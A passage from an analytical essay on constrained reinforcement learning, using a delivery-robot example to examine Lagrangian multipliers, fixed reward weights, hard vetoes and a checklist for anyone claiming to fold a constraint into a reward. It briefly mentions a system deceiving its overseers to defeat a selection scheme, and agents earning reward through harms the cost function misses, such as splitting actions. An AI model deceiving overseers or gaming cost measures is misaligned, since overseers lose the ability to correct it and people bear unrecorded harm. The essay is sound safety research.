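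Ramirez and colleagues consider this useful because a multiplier that never stops growing often means that its constraint cannot be satisfied. A fixed weight of 54.5 would also lead the robot to go slow and do twice the permitted damage, but a fixed weight gives no such warning. The warning is ambiguous, however, because the multiplier also grew without end in the example where the learned model predicted no damage, even though a safe action was available.

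An inflated multiplier can also cause problems later. If the owner now fits bumpers that make slow trips harmless, her limit allows one fast trip in twenty. But $\lambda$ falls by only 0.05 per trip, so the robot makes another 1,010 slow trips before it makes a fast one.

The effect can be worse in neural networks. For the first 7.5 million steps of training, Roy and colleagues gave their agent an impossible requirement, never to touch the ground, then replaced it with a feasible one for the last 2.5 million. The multiplier grew until the policy updates became unstable, and performance collapsed. They avoided the collapse by scaling the weights on the reward and all the constraints so that they added up to one. This keeps the updates bounded, but the penalty for a violation relative to the reward can still grow without limit, because the weight on the reward can shrink towards zero.

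### Whether a hard limit would do better

A defender of Lagrangian methods can say that most of these problems aren't specific to multipliers. If the cost function leaves out the parrot, a rule that forbids any measured cost leaves it out too. Osei's cap fails on the dirt in the corner just as the penalty does. No method can meet an impossible budget, and rare accidents are hard to count whichever method is used. Ramirez and colleagues add that a policy may meet its constraint in training and break it on new data, as the driving and arithmetic models did, but that penalties are no better in this respect. This all seems right, so an owner who replaces her multiplier with a stricter mechanism may gain very little if her measure of damage is poor.

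The defender can also say that the multiplier can be updated. When a fast trip starts to earn 12, an adapting multiplier climbs from 4 to 6. By the formula for cumulative violation, this takes about $2/\eta$ units of excess damage, or 2 units with $\eta=1$. That much damage is minor if it means scratched walls but may not be if it means injuries, and the multiplier starts to adjust only after the damage occurs. Adapting also requires a working measure of damage and a record of the limit throughout the robot's life. If an owner passes on only the finished reward, $r-4c$, the recipient gets neither the limit nor any instruction to revise the 4.

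Vamplew and colleagues suggest a more deliberate version, in which the system learns a set of policies for different trade-offs and a person or another system selects one. The selector then reviews the results and adjusts the choice, both after incidents and at regular intervals. Vamplew and colleagues admit that this might not work for a system much more intelligent than its overseers, which could deceive them.

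So the defence is strongest for the method that keeps a budget and an adapting multiplier. It supports much less strongly the claim that one fixed reward has captured the constraint, because each of its replies depends on something outside the reward.

### Requirements that shouldn't enter a sum

Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, argue that some requirements should not be put in a weighted sum, whoever sets the weights, because a high enough score on one value can hide a severe violation of another. They think safety, law and privacy sometimes act as vetoes, so a system should enforce them first and optimise only among the options that remain.

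Bao and colleagues give the example of a hospital manager who asks for a quick briefing to the board about a spreadsheet that a contractor may have leaked. A system that trades speed against privacy might put patients' details in the briefing if the request were urgent enough. They would have the system exclude those details first, then find out whether the manager has authority and whether a leak occurred, and only then write something useful.

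This is persuasive for the patients' details, because the system can leave them out entirely and still help. It is harder to apply to a robot whose every trip carries some risk. A veto on any risk would keep the robot at the depot. If the veto covered only risks above one in a million, someone would have to choose that number, and the robot would still trade smaller risks against deliveries. As in the parrot problem, a veto also works only if the system recognises when it applies.

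The argument also counts against constrained MDPs more than Bao and colleagues acknowledge. They recommend strict priorities or constrained optimisation for hard requirements and cite Safe RLHF in support, but Safe RLHF limits only average harm. As long as the multiplier adapts, higher reward can't make up for a violation, but caution in other answers can. Someone who thinks no amount of helpfulness excuses a leak is unlikely to think nine careful answers excuse it.

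They gave four current models 91 prompts that involved conflicts between values, disagreements or missing information, and judged that only 13.7% of the 364 responses handled the difficulty properly, or 27.2% counting partial successes. This suggests that models often fail to notice when a veto might apply. But the experiment doesn't test the weighted sum directly, and it doesn't show that training on a single reward caused the failures, because they didn't compare these models with ones trained differently.

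Bao and colleagues also answer the objection that such limits belong in policies and filters outside the model. They agree that a model shouldn't be its own moral authority, but argue that outside controls often don't take effect unless the model recognises and reports the conflict. The robot's equivalent would be a speed governor that its owner fits separately. It would limit the robot's speed whatever the price for fast trips, but only on the streets where she had thought to switch it on.

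### Questions for anyone who claims to have folded a constraint into a reward

1. Would you accept more of this harm if the reward were high enough? If so, at what rate? If not, what stops the system when the reward rises?
2. What exactly does the reward preserve: the optimal value, the policy, or the ranking of all policies? If it is the policy, does any other policy score as well or nearly as well, and how much harm would that one do?
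3. What was the limit, in what units, and who chose it? Does it apply to an average, to each run or to each person affected?
4. What happens if you raise the reward for the riskiest useful action by a fifth and retrain without touching the weight? What happens if that action becomes half as harmful?
5. After deployment, who measures the cost and who can change the multiplier? How much excess harm would occur before the change took effect?
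6. Has anyone tried to earn a high reward while causing harm that the cost function records as zero, including by splitting one large action into several small ones?
7. How many runs lie behind the estimate of cost, and how many would you expect to need before seeing the worst accident once?
8. Did the multiplier settle, hit a ceiling or keep growing? If it kept growing, how do you know whether the limit was impossible or the agent simply failed to learn which actions were harmful?
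9. Does the result assume that the transition probabilities are known? With uncertain ones, even the optimal values may differ.
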